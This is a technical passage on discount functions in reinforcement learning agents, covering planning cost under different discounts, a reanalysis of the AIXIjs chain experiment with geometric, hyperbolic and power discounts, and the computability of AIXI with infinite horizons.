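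In a finite Markov decision process the agent doesn't have to try every action sequence. It can work backwards from the end date, and for each step and state it stores the best action and the resulting value. Let V_t(s) be the best value from state s at step t. Then

V_t(s) = max_a E[(γ_t/Γ_t) · r_t + (Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t) · V_{t+1}(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps and no longer exponentially.

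If Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t is the same at every step, the weights are geometric. The equation is then the same at every age, and one table with an action for each state is enough. For any other weights, the two coefficients change with t, so the best action in a given state can change too, unless the environment has one policy that is best under all weights. In the earlier example with two routes, the quadratic agent switches from left to right as it ages, even though it chooses in the same state each time. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, counts geometric discounting among the strong assumptions of value iteration, the standard planning algorithm for these processes.

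For an agent that knows its environment and will run for 10,000 steps, 117 backward steps are enough under γ = 0.95, and the agent can reuse the resulting table indefinitely. Under quadratic weights, it needs 200,000 backward steps and a separate table for each of the 10,000 steps it runs.

A learning agent can't do all this in advance, because its model keeps changing. If it plans again at every step to the depths in the table above, it computes 590,000 backward steps over its life with geometric weights and about 950 million with quadratic ones. Outside Markov decision processes, the agent has no small set of states to tabulate, so it has to search through possible histories, and the computation again grows exponentially with depth.

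### A chain with a small and a large reward

AIXIjs is a browser-based platform for simulating AIXI and related agents. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) extended it to arbitrary discounts and tested three of them on a chain of states. Their agent, AIμ, knows the true environment μ, so it only has to plan.

The agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 4 and returns the agent to the start of the chain. The other moves it one state along the chain and gives nothing until the sixth move in a row, which gives 1,000. An agent that always persists collects 33,000 in 200 steps, while one that always takes the small reward collects 792. (The rewards lie outside [0,1], but dividing them all by 1,000 would not change the best policy.)

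The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. At each point in a simulated future it picks the action with the highest

V̂/(m · R) + C · √(ln T/T_a),

where V̂ is the average discounted reward found so far after that action, m is the search depth and R is the range of the rewards. T counts the visits to this point, and T_a counts how often the search has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often, and the constant C sets its size.

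| Discount | Values tested | Search depth | C | Simulated futures per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ^t | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κ · delay) | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Power, t^(−β) | β = 1.01 | 7 | 0.001 | 100,000 |

Lamont and colleagues detected inconsistency by comparing each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier. They didn't use older plans, because cutting off the search at its depth limit makes the last steps of a plan unreliable.

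The geometric agent never deviated from its plans. It always took the small reward for γ up to 0.4, varied between taking it and persisting at 0.5, and always persisted from 0.6 on.

The hyperbolic agent procrastinated at κ = 1.8. At each of the 200 steps, it planned to take the small reward once more and then persist for six steps, but at the next step it made the same plan again, so it never left the start. At all other values of κ it kept to its plans. According to the full paper, the agent persists when κ is above 1.8, but in the conference abstract Lamont and colleagues report that it persists when κ is below 1.8. The abstract must be right, since a larger κ gives less weight to distant rewards.

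The power agent took the small reward for about 100 steps. It then alternated between taking the small reward and holding out for the large one, spending less time on the small reward each time, and by the end it always held out for the large reward. Its total was 15,412, which corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. It never deviated from its plans. On a poster about the experiment, Lamont and colleagues write that the growing effective horizon directly caused the switch.

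### What the weights alone predict

The chain is simple enough to check this by hand. At step 1, an agent with β = 1.01 can persist for six steps, which is worth 1000 · 6^(−1.01) = 163.7, or take six small rewards, which are worth

4 · (1 + 2^(−1.01) + … + 6^(−1.01)) = 9.7.

Delaying the start by a step is no better, and both comparisons favour persisting even more at later ages. An agent that planned exactly would therefore persist from step 1, not from step 100. So would an agent using a perfect search only seven steps deep. The agent's horizon was already long at step 1, when the earlier formula with an exponent of 1.01 gives a half-weight horizon of about 10^30 steps. Quadratic weights also favour persisting, by 23.8 to 3.4 for the small rewards.

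The weights alone would cause a switch near step 100 only if the small reward were about 163, just below the average of 166.7 per step earned by persisting. With a small reward of 150, the agent should switch at step 24.

The hyperbolic result is also off. Over ten steps, starting to persist now instead of one step later changes the weighted sum by

(κ/(1 + 6κ)) · (1000/(1 + 5κ) − 24),

if the next reward has a delay of zero. This is positive for κ below 8.13, so the agent should persist at every value that Lamont and colleagues tested. Above 8.13 the best plan is to take one small reward and then persist, which is the plan that the simulated agent kept making at 1.8. An exact planner would procrastinate in this way at every κ above the threshold and not at a single value.

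| Discount | Simulated agent | Exact planning |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | persists from γ = 0.6, wavers at 0.5 | persists from about γ = 0.36 |
| Hyperbolic | persists below κ = 1.8, procrastinates at 1.8 | persists below κ = 8.13, procrastinates above |
| Power, β = 1.01 | persists after about 100 steps | persists from step 1 |

At γ = 0.5, persisting is worth 31.3 over the first six steps and taking the small rewards is worth 7.9. This gap counts against Lamont and colleagues' suggestion that the geometric agent wavered there because the two policies are worth nearly the same. In all three cases the simulated agent was more short-sighted than its discount weights implied.

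### How the search affected the result

Aslanides had already varied C on the same chain, with a geometric discount of 0.99, 600 simulated futures per decision and a search depth of six. With C = 0.01, the agent was too short-sighted and took the small reward. It behaved optimally with C between 0.05 and 0.5, and with C from 1 to 10 it found the large reward, but not reliably. A search with a small bonus soon finds the small reward and then rarely tries six persistent moves in a row, the only way to discover the large one.

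This probably explains the power agent's switch. The search uses the weights t^(−1.01) without rescaling them, so the value of persisting for six steps falls from 163.7 at step 1 to 9.1 at step 100, while the bonus stays the same. Under Aslanides's discount of 0.99, persisting is worth about 950. Relative to that value, the power agent's C = 0.001 is equivalent to a C of about 0.006 in his experiment at step 1 and about 0.1 at step 100. His agent was already too short-sighted at 0.01, which is larger than 0.006, but behaved optimally in the range that includes 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of simulated futures. Lamont and colleagues noticed that the values shrink and chose a small C so that the bonus wouldn't outweigh them later, but this probably made the bonus too small at the start.

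One could test the explanation by dividing all values by the total weight of the steps the search covers. Dividing by a positive number affects a search with a fixed bonus but not an exact planner. If the explanation is right, the agent would then behave nearly the same at step 1 and step 100.

The experiment shows that hyperbolic weights can make a planning agent procrastinate for ever, and that the platform can run agents with different discounts. It isn't good evidence that a growing horizon changed the agent's behaviour. It also can't test learning, or whether any discount makes an agent self-optimising, because AIμ knows the chain from the start and never has to decide whether to explore.

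The two-armed bandit described earlier would be a better test, because a Bayes-optimal agent should eventually try the unknown arm under quadratic weights but never under γ = 0.95. The agent can also calculate each choice exactly in this bandit, so search errors can't affect the result.

AIXIjs includes agents that learn, but their short search depth makes it hard to test the effect of horizons. Thompson sampling and BayesExp are supposed to commit to a plan for H_t(ε) steps. In AIXIjs they commit for the search depth instead, because the true horizon is usually much longer than the program can search. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps, while Aslanides typically searched six steps ahead. Planning already took well over 99% of the running time, and he notes that a deeper search needs exponentially more simulated futures to stay accurate.

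*AIXIjs*, the platform's website by Aslanides, defines the horizon by the remaining weight without dividing by Γ_t, so anyone programming the true horizon would need to correct the formula. With quadratic weights and ε = 0.05, the website's formula gives a horizon of 10 steps at age 10 and zero from age 20 on. The correct horizon is 380 steps at age 20 and keeps growing with age.

### AIXI with an infinite horizon

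These agents know their environment or have a short list of candidates, whereas AIXI considers every computable environment and is itself uncomputable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) ask how uncomputable AIXI is and whether an infinite horizon makes it more so.

Leike and Hutter use a standard scale of difficulty. At level 1, a program can compute the answer. Problems at level 2 are called limit computable: a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Higher levels need a device that can answer questions no program can, such as whether a given program ever stops. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at level 2 or below, because no program can even approximate an agent at a higher level.

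One obstacle is ties between actions. Suppose a program can calculate the values of two actions to any accuracy. If the values differ, it will eventually find out which is larger. If they are equal, it may go on calculating for ever without being sure, even though either action would be equally good.

The program can avoid this obstacle by settling for an action whose value is within ε of the best. It calculates both values to within ε/2 and takes the action with the higher estimate. That action's true value is at most ε below the other's, whether or not there is a tie.

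The second obstacle comes from the infinite horizon. AIXI's class includes programs that stop producing percepts. Hutter's 2005 definition of value takes the expected sum of the first m rewards over histories that last m steps, then lets m go to infinity. Only histories that go on forever count in the limit, so an environment that gives a reward of 1 and then stops has value 0. The extra limit also makes the value harder to compute. It isn't needed with a finite lifetime, because m is fixed.

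Leike and Hutter replace this definition with a recursive one, which adds the next reward to the value of what follows. It also counts rewards from histories that later stop, so with γ = 0.95 the same environment has a value of 0.05. The two definitions agree for environments that never stop. The table gives the level that they prove sufficient in each case.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
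|---|---|---|
| Known environment, finite lifetime or discounted | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, discounted, 2005 definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI, discounted, recursive definition | 3 | 2 |

Under the 2005 definition, AIXI is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy with an infinite discounted horizon than with a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter prove that with the infinite horizon, even an ε-optimal agent, one whose value is within ε of optimal, is not limit computable. Under the recursive definition the extra level disappears, and an ε-optimal discounted AIXI is limit computable.

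This is still far from a usable algorithm. When the environment is known, H_t(ε) gives the search depth, so the program can stop there with a known bound on its error. For AIXI, the program's output will eventually be an ε-optimal action, but no program can calculate how long that takes.
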